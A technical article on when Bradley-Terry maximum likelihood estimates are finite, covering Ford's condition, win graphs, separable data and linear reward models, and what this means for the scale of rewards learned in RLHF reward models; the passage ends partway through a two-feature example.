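# When Bradley-Terry Reward Models Have No Finite Maximum Likelihood Estimate: Separable Preference Data and the Scale of Learned Rewards

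## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model and reward models

The Bradley-Terry model turns the results of pairwise comparisons into a numerical score for each item. The items may be chess players, wines or answers from a chatbot, and each comparison records only which of two items won. Statisticians fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed results as probable as possible. AI developers use the same method to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. Many sets of results have best-fitting scores, but some do not, and this can happen with only two items.

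Suppose A beats B in all 10 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model gives the items scores r_A and r_B, and the probability that A wins a comparison depends only on the gap between them, Δ = r_A − r_B. This probability is given by the logistic function, σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which equals one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. If the comparisons are independent, the likelihood of the data, which is the probability of ten wins out of ten, is σ(Δ)^10.

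| Gap Δ | Probability that A wins once, σ(Δ) | Likelihood of ten wins, σ(Δ)^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.615 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9995 |

The right-hand column keeps rising as the gap grows, because the slope of the log-likelihood, 10(1 − σ(Δ)), is positive at every finite gap. A larger gap therefore always fits better, and the likelihood approaches its upper limit of 1 without reaching it. Since no finite gap is best, statisticians say that the maximum likelihood estimate "does not exist". An infinite gap would mean that B can never win, which ten comparisons hardly establish.

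More wins for A do not help, since σ(Δ)^1000 has no maximum either, but a single loss makes the estimate finite. If A wins 9 of 10 comparisons, the likelihood is σ(Δ)^9 · (1 − σ(Δ)), which peaks where σ(Δ) = 0.9, at a gap of log 9, or about 2.2. Beyond that point, the one loss becomes so improbable that the likelihood falls.

### The model and its likelihood

The older way to write the model gives each item i a positive strength π_i and sets

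P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins three times in four. Writing r_i = log π_i and dividing top and bottom by π_i gives the form with scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j).

A score is therefore the logarithm of an item's strength, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first item is preferred to the second. A difference of 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1.

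Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929) to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it again in 1952, possibly without knowing of Zermelo's paper (Glickman, *Introductory note to 1928*). Bradley had come to the problem from taste tests, where people can say which of two samples they prefer but have no natural scale for measuring either.

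*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through an ordinary fit to one such test, with 372 comparisons of four variants of a food product. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 tastings, and every variant lost at least some comparisons to each variant it was compared with. The fitted strengths, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. These give variant 2 an 83% chance of beating variant 1, close to the 80% observed. They also give variant 3 a 62% chance of beating variant 4, although nobody had compared those two directly. The method is attractive because it fits all the results at once with a few numbers, which also predict the missing comparisons.

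For any number of items, let w_ij be the number of times i beat j. Multiplying the probabilities of all the results and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = Σ w_ij log σ(r_i − r_j),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The scores enter only through their differences. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so the data cannot say where zero lies, and whoever fits the model has to choose a convention. Zermelo made the strengths in his chess example add up to 100. Today the usual choice is to make the scores add up to 0.

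Changing the reward scale, meaning the overall size of the gaps between scores, does change the probabilities. In the 9-of-10 example, doubling every score would turn odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, which fits the data worse. The likelihood determines both the order of the items and the scale when a finite estimate exists, but only the order in the 10-of-10 example.

### How a reward model is trained

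A reward model takes a prompt (the text a user sends) and a response, and returns a single number, the reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: start from a language model and attach a small linear layer that converts its last internal representation of the text into one number. The training data consist of triples (x, y_w, y_l), where x is a prompt, y_w is the response that a labeller preferred and y_l is the one the labeller rejected. For each triple, the loss is

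−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and training adjusts the parameters of the network to make the average loss small.

This loss is the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, averaged over the triples. Each response to a given prompt is an item, and its reward is its score. A triple records one win of y_w over y_l, to which the model gives the probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Summing the logarithms of these probabilities over all N triples gives ℓ(r), and the average loss is −ℓ(r)/N, so minimising the loss maximises the likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes training a reward model as "logistic regression on reward differences". If a dataset contains the same pair ten times with A preferred every time, those triples contribute −10 log σ(Δ) to −ℓ(r), where Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of the other response. This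 contribution falls towards zero as Δ grows.

Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, not across prompts, so a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the loss. A reward of 0.8 therefore has "no stable meaning" across prompts, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) puts it. In Zermelo's model, each chess player's score could be adjusted independently, but a reward network computes the rewards for all prompts from one set of parameters, so a parameter change that raises one reward will usually change many others.

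The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling after the model ranks a pair correctly. It is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the winner's reward is higher by 1, 0.05 when it is higher by 3 and 0.007 when it is higher by 5. A network that already ranks every training pair correctly can therefore still lower its loss by multiplying all its rewards by a constant greater than 1. Textbook accounts of the loss tend to leave out the reward scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the objective as requiring only that the model rank pairs correctly, which is a fair description of the labels, since they don't record how much better the winner was, but not of the loss.

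Fixing the reward of one reference response removes the free constant but does not guarantee that the likelihood has a maximiser. In the 10-of-10 example, no finite r_A maximises the likelihood even with r_B set to 0. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) state in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the likelihood has a unique maximiser once the reward of one reference response is known, but this also requires a condition on the data.

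This discussion concerns reward models that output a number and are trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. *RRC* (2026) calls these discriminative, in contrast to generative reward models, which write out their judgement as text. Generative models have become common, but most conventional reward models are still discriminative, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026).

### What the reward is for

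Developers use a reward model to train a policy, which is the language model that will answer users, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. (π is also the standard symbol for strengths, but from here on it means a policy.) In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts probability towards responses with high rewards.

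Left unchecked, this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an imitation of its labellers' judgement and is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and fluent mathematics with badly wrong answers among the symptoms. The standard safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise is

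average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference policy. This divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The KL coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

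Under this objective, the scale of the rewards matters but their zero point does not. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt adds the same amount to the objective for every policy, so the best policy does not change. Doubling all the rewards while β stays fixed halves the relative weight of the penalty, so the best policy moves further from the reference. If the comparisons do not determine the reward scale, they also do not determine how far training should move the policy. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it uses the same likelihood.

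### When the labeller is an AI

At first, people provided the labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced some of these with labels from a language model, the AI labeller. They gave it each prompt and two responses as a multiple-choice question, asking which response was better according to a written principle. They then trained a reward model on the answers, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, and trained the policy against that reward model. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Lambert now counts it among the field's default methods.

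Price is one reason to use AI preference labels instead of human ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs about a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert also says that, as a rule of thumb, human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data are "low-noise and high-bias". Noise here means that people disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. This difference bears directly on the likelihood, because disagreement is what gave the 9-of-10 example a finite estimate.

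If 70 of 100 people prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting gap between the responses' rewards is log(70/30), about 0.85. An AI labeller may have different preferences, so *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) gives the AI judge its own preference probability for each comparison, which may differ from people's. If the AI labeller picks A all 100 times, it ranks the responses in the same order as people do, but no finite gap fits best. Some training sets use no labeller. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* always treats the caption that came with an image as better than an altered version of it, so no comparison can go the other way.

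Bradley knew that estimates could diverge when some items always beat others, and in 1982 he called these problems "not usually encountered in applications". That was reasonable for taste tests. Each pair in the example above had at least 54 tastings, enough for the weaker product to win a few. But a preference dataset for a reward model often has only one label per pair. Taken alone, such a pair is 1 win out of 1, which gives no finite reward gap for the same reason that 10 out of 10 gives none. Only the other comparisons can keep the rewards finite, through the parameters that all the responses share.

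Lambert notes that most reward models have no regularisation (an extra term in the loss that would hold the rewards down), and developers commonly make a single pass through the data. Training stops after finitely many steps, so the learned rewards are always finite. They can approximate a maximum of the likelihood only if one exists; otherwise they only reflect how far the gaps between rewards had grown when training stopped. For items with one free score each, Lester Ford gave a simple condition in 1957 for a maximum to exist. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) assumes this condition at the outset. For a neural network trained on the labels of a very consistent AI, it is much less obvious when the loss has a finite minimiser, and what the rewards mean when it has none.

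## When a finite estimate exists: the condition of Zermelo and Ford

Ford's condition is that, however the items are split into two nonempty groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. If this holds, the likelihood has a finite maximiser, which is unique apart from a constant added to all the scores. If any split fails, there is no unique finite estimate, and usually no finite estimate at all. Two items allow only one split. The 10-of-10 example fails because B never beat A, and the 9-of-10 example passes because each item beat the other.

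The theorem applies to a tabular model, which has one free score per item and no parameters shared between items. Ford stated it for strengths. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) restate it for scores in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* and show that it holds under any convention that fixes the zero point. Requiring two items to have equal scores does not fix the zero point, because the same constant can still be added to every score.

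Hunter (2004), in *MM algorithms for generalized Bradley–Terry models*, repeats Ford's argument that the likelihood has no maximum when the items in one group won every comparison against the rest. Doubling the strength of each item in the winning group adds log 2, or about 0.69, to its score. The gaps inside each group stay the same, so the results there are as probable as before. Every result between the groups becomes more probable, which raises the likelihood. This works from any starting scores, so no finite scores maximize the likelihood.

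### The win graph

Checking every split soon becomes impractical because ten items have 511 splits and thirty have more than 500 million. An equivalent test uses the win graph, a directed graph with an arrow from i to j if i beat j at least once. Ford's condition holds exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every item to every other.

The two tests agree. If the graph is not strongly connected, some item cannot reach all the others. That item and the items it can reach form a group with no arrows leading out, so no member ever beat an item outside the group, and this split fails Ford's condition. Conversely, if no member of a group ever beat an item outside it, no path leads out of the group, and the graph is not strongly connected.

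The graph has the same arrow between two items whether one beat the other once or a thousand times, so the number of wins affects the value of the estimate but not whether it exists. Some failures of the condition are easy to spot, such as an unbeaten item, which has no arrow coming in, or a winless item, which has none going out. An item that appears in only one comparison is always either unbeaten or winless.

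Such cases occur in ordinary sports data. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, cites the 2007 and 2008 seasons of the National Football League, in which each of the 32 teams played only 13 of the others. The Detroit Lions won no games in 2008, so the condition failed. Hunter found the same problem in the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, using an extension of the model that handles rankings of many competitors. Four of the 87 drivers came last in every race they entered, so Hunter removed them and fitted the model to the other 83.

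### Why strong connection is enough

The other half of the theorem says that a strongly connected win graph guarantees a finite estimate. The proof looks at what happens to the log-likelihood when the scores move off in some direction. Start from any scores r and choose a direction v, so that after moving a distance t the score of item i is r_i + t·v_i. The log-likelihood is then

ℓ(r + tv) = Σ w_ij log σ(r_i − r_j + t(v_i − v_j)).

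Each observed win of i over j contributes one term, whose behaviour depends on v_i and v_j:

- If v_i > v_j, the winner pulls away from the loser and the term rises towards zero.
- If v_i = v_j, the term stays constant.
- If v_i < v_j, the loser overtakes the winner and the term falls without limit, roughly in proportion to t.

No term can exceed zero, so if one term falls to minus infinity, the sum does too. The log-likelihood stays bounded only if v_i ≥ v_j for every observed win of i over j.

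Now suppose the win graph is strongly connected, and take any two items i and j. A path of wins leads from i to j, and v cannot increase at any step along it, so v_i ≥ v_j. Another path leads back, so v_j ≥ v_i. All the entries of v are therefore equal, so moving along v shifts every score by the same amount. Once a convention such as "the scores add up to zero" removes this shift, the log-likelihood falls to minus infinity in every remaining direction. It is also concave, because log σ is concave, and a concave function that falls to minus infinity in every direction has a maximum.

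A slightly different argument limits how far apart the scores can be at that maximum. Let G be the gap between the highest and lowest scores among n items. Some path of at most n − 1 wins leads from the lowest item to the highest. The score rises by G in total along this path, so it rises by at least G/(n − 1) in some step. In that step, an item beat another whose score was at least that much higher, and this result contributes no more than −G/(n − 1) to the log-likelihood. Giving every item the same score yields −N log 2 for N comparisons. The best scores must do at least as well, so their G is at most (n − 1)·N·log 2, which is a loose but finite limit.

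The condition for a finite estimate to be unique is weaker than the condition for one to exist. Hunter shows that, with the shift removed, the log-likelihood is strictly concave whenever the comparisons connect all the items, regardless of which items won. A strictly concave function has at most one maximum, but it may have none, as in the 10-of-10 example.

### Arbitrary gaps and infinite gaps

A split can fail Ford's condition because nobody compared items across the two groups. Suppose A and B play each other, C and D play each other, and there are no other games. Raising the scores of A and B by the same amount doesn't change the probability of any game played, so the log-likelihood is flat in that direction. If each player has beaten their opponent at least once, the log-likelihood has infinitely many maxima, and the gap between A and C can be any number, however many more games are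 played within the pairs.

If the groups did meet and one of them won every time, the log-likelihood keeps rising as their scores move apart, so the estimated gap between them is infinite. Such data are called separable, which means that some scoring of the items never places a loser above the winner and places at least one winner strictly above its loser. Separable data are completely separable if some scoring gets every comparison strictly right, and quasi-separable if every such scoring ties at least one comparison. A finite estimate exists exactly when the data are not separable, and it is unique up to adding a constant to every score if the comparisons also link all the items. These terms also apply to logistic regression, of which the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

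In a tabular model, Ford's condition would have to hold for each prompt separately, because labellers never compare responses across prompts. The condition always fails for a prompt whose responses a labeller has ranked once from best to worst, even if the developer turns that ranking into many pairs.

Zermelo had already analysed tournaments that fail the test. As Glickman explains, Zermelo proved that any tournament splits uniquely into "prime" tournaments, which correspond to the strongly connected components of the win graph and may contain only one player. Between any two components, either one side won every game or no games were played. If the components have a definite order, maximising the likelihood means maximising it separately within each component, while the ratio of the strength of a player in a lower component to that of a player in a higher one goes to zero. Zermelo also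 recognised that some components have no order, for instance when their players never met.

Ford apparently knew neither Zermelo's paper nor Bradley and Terry's, and rederived only the part of Zermelo's result about tournaments that form a single piece. Ford's statement of the condition is cleaner, which may be why later authors usually cite it. But Zermelo's result is more informative for data that fail the condition, because it shows which gaps are still meaningful.

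### Classifying every pair

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) turns this idea into a procedure that classifies each pair of items by the paths between them.

| Paths in the win graph | Gap between i and j | Fitted probability that i beats j |
|---|---|---|
| From i to j and from j to i | Finite | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| From i to j only | Infinite | 1 |
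| Neither | Arbitrary | Any value |

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw an arrow for every observed win.
2. Compute the transitive closure of the graph, which has an arrow from i to j whenever a path leads from i to j. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm does this by taking each item k in turn and adding an arrow from i to j if there are already arrows from i to k and from k to j. For n items this takes on the order of n³ operations.
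3. Read off the class of each pair from the table.
4. Discard the comparisons between items with an infinite gap, and fit the model to the rest. All the remaining estimates are finite.

Checking only whether a finite estimate exists is faster. Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds the strongly connected components in time proportional to the number of items plus the number of arrows, so the test is fast even for millions of comparisons.

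Butler and Whelan recommend classifying the pairs before fitting the model. The usual fitting methods are iterative and assume that a finite estimate exists. When none exists, they converge slowly or not at all, and this is usually why a program reaches its iteration limit.

Arbitrary gaps can arise even when the comparisons link every item. Suppose A beat C, B beat C, and nobody compared A with B. Maximizing the likelihood pushes both A and B infinitely far above C, but no chain of wins leads from A to B or from B to A, so the gap between them can take any value.

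A four-item example shows why checking for unbeaten and winless items is not enough. A and B play each other twice and win once each, as do C and D. A and B also each play C and D once, and win all four of these games. Every item has at least one win and one loss. Paths run both ways within each pair, so the gap within each pair is finite, and by symmetry it is zero. But no arrow leads from C or D back to A or B, so the gap between the two pairs is infinite.

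If A and B have a score of g and C and D have a score of zero, each of the four results within the pairs has probability one half, and each of the four results between the pairs has probability σ(g). The likelihood is therefore σ(g)⁴/16. It rises from 0.004 at g = 0 to 0.038 at g = 2 and 0.061 at g = 5, and it approaches 0.0625 without reaching it. The limit is below 1 because the data are only quasi-separable, since no scoring can rank the winner strictly higher in both A's win over B and B's win over A.

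Butler and Whelan consider a version where A's win over C is the only game between the pairs. The classification is the same, because the transitive closure adds the other three arrows. B, for example, has a path to D through A and C. Since infinite gaps are awkward to report, Butler and Whelan suggest giving each item the share of games it would win, according to the fitted probabilities, if it played every other item equally often. They use one half for any arbitrary probability. A and B would each win 83.3% of their games, and C and D would each win 16.7%. This gives a sensible ranking but does not measure how much better A is than C.

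In a similar example from Yan, item 1 leads item 2 by 2 wins to 1, item 4 leads item 3 by the same score, and item 1 beats item 4 in the only game between the two pairs. Yan makes the estimate finite by adding a small fictitious count ε to each item's wins over every opponent it played. As ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001, the ratio of item 1's strength to item 2's approaches 2, the ratio of their wins. The ratio of item 1's strength to item 4's goes from about 11 to 100 and then to 1,000, and the real data give no reason to prefer any of these three values.

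### Total orders and a single upset

Suppose a labeller ranks all the items from best to worst and always prefers the higher-ranked one. If the worst item scores 1, the next 2, and so on up the ranking, then the preferred item has the strictly higher score in every comparison. The data are therefore completely separable, and multiplying the scores by a large enough number brings the likelihood as close to 1 as we like.

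If a labeller's choices always follow a total order, every arrow in the win graph points down the ranking, so no path leads back up. The dataset therefore has no finite estimate, no matter which pairs the labeller compares or how often. Comparing each item with its neighbour in the ranking is enough to recover the order, but it leaves the reward scale undetermined.

A finite estimate needs some upsets, meaning wins by lower-ranked items. Suppose each item has beaten the one just below it at least once. If item j then beats a higher-ranked item i, all the items from i to j become strongly connected, because a path of wins leads down the ranking from i to j and the upset leads back. If the only upset among ten items is the fourth beating the third, the gap between those two is finite and the other 44 gaps are infinite. A single upset makes all the gaps finite only if the last item beats the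 first. Otherwise it takes several upsets that together cross every boundary between neighbouring ranks.

The smallest interesting case has three items, with each pair compared m times. A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C in all but one comparison. C's single win over A completes a cycle of wins through all three items, so the estimate is finite.

To find it, note first that the gap between A and B must equal the gap between B and C. Reversing every result and swapping the names A and C gives back the same data, and the estimate is unique. Call this common gap d, so that A is 2d above C. At the maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals its observed number, a property that Butler and Whelan attribute to Fienberg. The same then holds for losses, and A lost once:

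m(1 − σ(d)) + m(1 − σ(2d)) = 1.

Writing x = e^d and dividing by m gives

1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 + x²) = 1/m.

For large m the solution is very close to x = m, and so d ≈ ln m.

| Comparisons per pair, m | Gap between neighbours, d | Gap between A and C | Observed rate of C beating A | Fitted probability of C beating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.31 | 4.62 | 0.1 | 0.0097 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 9.21 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
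| 1,000 | 6.91 | 13.82 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The upset makes the estimate finite and also sets the scale of all the scores. With m = 1,000 there are 3,000 comparisons, of which 2,999 agree with the ranking. With only those, the gaps would grow without bound, but the one upset keeps the neighbouring gaps at 6.91. If C had won twice instead of once, the right-hand side of the equation would be 2/1,000. The neighbouring gaps would then be about ln 500, or 6.21, so changing one label in 3,000 would shrink every gap by about a tenth.

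The last two columns of the table show that the model also fits the most important pair, A and C, poorly. C beat A once in 1,000 games, but the fitted probability that C wins a game against A is one in a million. The likelihood equations require A's expected number of losses to equal its actual total of one, but they don't require the losses to match for each opponent. The fitted probabilities place nearly all of that expected loss in the games against B, although B never beat A. Additive scores make this hard to avoid because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

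A finite estimate is therefore no evidence that the model fits. In the extreme case, C beats A every time, and the three items form a perfect cycle. The win graph is strongly connected, the right-hand side of the equation is 1, and the solution is d = 0. All three items get the same score, so the model gives each result a probability of one half, even though the results never varied. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, similarly use a cycle of 20 items as a dataset that has a finite estimate but is very unlikely to arise from a Bradley-Terry model.

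### How likely a finite estimate is

If the results are random, rather than fixed in advance as assumed so far, the probability that a finite estimate exists depends on how lopsided the contests are and how many take place. This probability is always below 1, because any item may win or lose all its games by luck. An estimate that is sometimes infinite has no ordinary standard deviation, so Hunter warns against reading the standard errors that software reports as the true standard deviations of the scores.

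Han and colleagues give a simple guarantee for n items whose results follow a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that the comparisons link all the items and that every pair that meets does so at least L times. Let κ be the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest, so that κ/(1 + κ) is the highest win rate of any item over another. Then a finite, unique estimate exists with probability at least

1 − n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L.

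If the two items in every pair that meets each beat the other at least once, then every link in the win graph runs both ways and the graph is strongly connected. The chance that a given item wins all its games against a given opponent is at most (κ/(1 + κ))^L, and there are at most n(n − 1) ordered pairs of item and opponent for which this can happen.

For ten items and a highest win rate of 0.9, making 100 comparisons per pair reduces the chance that no finite estimate exists to below 0.24%. Higher win rates require many more comparisons for the same guarantee.

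| Highest win rate | Comparisons per pair for the same guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | about 1,050 |
| 0.999 | about 10,500 |

These numbers are sufficient but often far higher than necessary, because the argument requires an upset in every pair when a few well-placed upsets would be enough. For example, if ten items have evenly spaced scores and the best beats the worst 99.9% of the time, the better of two neighbours wins only 68% of the time, so upsets between neighbours are common. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to fail Ford's condition shows that nine comparisons per pair give the same assurance as the 10,500 in the table. If instead one item beats each of nine equal rivals 99.9% of the time, about 670 comparisons per pair are needed. The highest win rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the number needed, which depends on whether some split of the items into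 two groups has very few upsets between the groups.

A theorem in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) takes this into account. Each pair has a weight equal to its share of all N comparisons multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of the two beats the other. A pair with p = 0.5 has 250 times the weight of an equally frequent pair with p = 0.999. These weights define a matrix, the Fisher information, whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue λ₂ is small when removing edges with little total weight would split the graph in two. The theorem states that if λ₂ is at least 2 log n/N, then Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√n.

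This bound is no use for ten items, where 2/√n is 0.63, but for large collections it is much better than the simpler bound. For 1,000 items that all meet one another, with no win rate above 0.999, it requires only 14 comparisons per pair to limit the chance of failure to 6.3%. The bound from Han and colleagues would require about 16,600 for the same guarantee. With so many opponents, even an item that beats each of them 99.9% of the time will probably lose to at least one.

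Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao found the same effect in 1999 for tournaments in which every pair meets equally often. They proved that a finite estimate becomes almost certain as the number of items grows, if κ grows more slowly than √(n/log n). Bong and Rinaldo point out that the proof also works under the weaker requirement that κ grow more slowly than n/log n.

Ford's condition fails much more often when each item meets only a few others. Yan, Xu and Yang (2011), in *Grouped sparse paired comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model*, simulated about 100 items divided into groups, each with the same range of strengths. Every item met each other member of its own group and each member of the neighbouring groups once, so items had fewer opponents when there were more groups. The table gives the share of 10,000 simulated tournaments that failed the condition.

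| Strength ratio κ (highest win rate) | About 5 groups | About 10 groups | About 21 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.50) | 0% | 0% | 12.7% |
| 3.2 (0.76) | 0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| 10 (0.91) | 0% | 4.7% | 89.2% |
| 32 (0.97) | 4.3% | 40.5% | 99.4% |
| 100 (0.99) | 36.7% | 87.9% | 100% |

With 21 groups, the condition sometimes fails even when all the items are equally strong, because some item wins all or loses all of its few games. When the highest win rate is 0.91, which still allows many upsets, nearly nine in ten tournaments have no finite estimate. Each item in this design still has around ten or more opponents, whereas a response in a preference dataset often appears in only one comparison.

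All these probabilities assume finite true scores, so every possible upset eventually happens and more comparisons always help. If the labeller follows a total order, the highest win rate is exactly 1, so (κ/(1 + κ))^L equals 1 for every L, and repeating the comparisons only adds wins to existing arrows.

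## How the condition changes when a model computes the scores

Ford's condition suits data in which a few items are each compared many times, but preference datasets contain many items with few comparisons each. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a chatbot arena, where people rank language models by comparing their answers. By 2024, one arena had collected over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N comparisons, which for 100,000 responses is about 1.2 million, while the dataset has 50,000.

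If each response has its own free score and appears in only one comparison, the dataset splits into two-player tournaments of one game each. The winner never loses, so Ford's condition fails for every pair and every estimated reward gap is infinite. Label noise doesn't change this, because even a labeller who picks at random leaves each pair with a winner that has no losses.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of this for direct preference optimisation with any positive KL coefficient. If no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, every global minimiser of the loss makes the gap in every training pair infinite. The same argument applies to a tabular reward model, because the pairs share no parameters and each gap can grow on its own.

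Collecting a few extra labels per pair only partly solves the problem. If each label independently favours response A with probability 0.8, two labels agree 68% of the time and all five labels agree 33% of the time. In a dataset of 10,000 such pairs with five labels each, about 3,300 pairs would still have an infinite score gap.

The pairs from a single ranking fail Ford's condition, however many responses are ranked. For its InstructGPT models in 2022, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the comparisons between neighbours in a ranking determine whether a finite estimate exists. The other comparisons follow from these by transitivity, so with nine responses, using all 36 pairs gives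 the same answer as using only the eight pairs of neighbours.

In an actual reward model the responses share parameters, which can make the estimate finite even when every pair has a single label.

### Separation when the reward is linear

The simplest model that shares parameters is a linear reward, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, or features, that describe the response, and w is a list of d weights. A reward model takes this form if the developer freezes the language model and trains only the final linear layer, in which case φ is the last internal representation of the text. For each comparison, define the difference vector

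z = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l).

The reward gap between winner and loser is w · z, so the log-likelihood is the sum of log σ(w · z) over all comparisons. As Sun and colleagues note, this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

Adelin Albert and John Anderson worked out in 1984 when logistic regression has a finite estimate. In the notation used here, no finite estimate exists if some w satisfies

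w · z ≥ 0 for every comparison, and w · z > 0 for at least one.

A finite estimate exists if there is no such w. The condition on w is the earlier definition of separable data, except that the features must be able to produce the scores. The reason is the same as for free scores, except that the weights move instead of the scores.

Moving the weights in some directions changes no gap. Prompt length, for example, is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of z and its weight can take any value. Sablica and colleagues therefore ignore such directions when deciding whether a finite estimate exists. These directions affect only whether the estimate is unique, like the arbitrary gap between players whose groups never met.

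Ford's condition is the special case with one indicator feature per item. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe the ordinary model in this way. Item i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the weights are the free scores, and a win of i over j gives w · z = w_i − w_j. The two conditions then match:

- Suppose one group won every game against the rest, and there was at least one such game. Give its members weight 1 and everyone else weight 0. Then w · z is 1 for games between the groups and 0 for games within them, so the data are separable.
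- Suppose some w separates the data. Pick a game whose winner has a strictly higher weight than its loser, and form a group of all the items whose weight is at least the winner's. Nobody outside the group can have beaten a member, so Ford's condition fails.

Butler and Whelan derived their classification of pairs from Albert and Anderson's condition by similar reasoning.

Sablica and colleagues also prove an equivalent condition that makes the role of sharing easier to see. The data are not separable exactly when some choice of positive multipliers λ, one per comparison, makes the λz sum to zero. With indicator features, the multipliers describe a flow along the arrows of the win graph, with equal amounts entering and leaving each item. Such a flow can use every arrow only if every arrow lies on a cycle of wins. With a linear reward, the comparisons only have to cancel in feature space, and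 comparisons from unrelated prompts can do that without forming a cycle among the same responses.

The condition is also easy to check with a linear program. The one in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) maximises, in this setting, the sum of w · z over the comparisons, subject to w · z ≥ 0 for each comparison and every weight being between −1 and 1. The data are separable exactly when the maximum is above zero. If a subset of the comparisons is not separable and its difference vectors span the same space as those of the full set, then the full set has a finite estimate. A separable subset does not settle whether the full set is separable, because the remaining comparisons may rule out every w that separates the subset.

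Features can make the estimate finite only when they replace the free scores, because they then restrict which scores the model can produce. Dong, Han and colleagues (2024) show in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* that if an item's features are the same in every comparison, adding them to a model with free scores leaves the maximum likelihood unchanged, because the free scores can absorb whatever the features contribute. The text of a response doesn't change between comparisons, so adding a free score for each response to a reward model would return it to the tabular case.

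Replacing the logistic function with another does not avoid the problem. According to *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Tang and Ye, 2020), the same condition applies to the probit model, which uses the normal distribution function. *Tail variation and separation in reference-ratio categorical regression* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) identifies models in which separable data can have a finite estimate, but these models need at least three possible outcomes, and a comparison without ties has two.

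### An example with two features

Suppose a reward model has two features and there are three prompts with two responses each. In the first comparison, the winner is one unit higher on feature 1 and equal on feature 2, so z = (1, 0). In the second, the winner is one unit higher on feature 2 and equal on feature 1, so z = (0, 1). The weights (1, 1) score the winner strictly higher in both comparisons, so the data are completely separable and increasing the weights always improves the fit.

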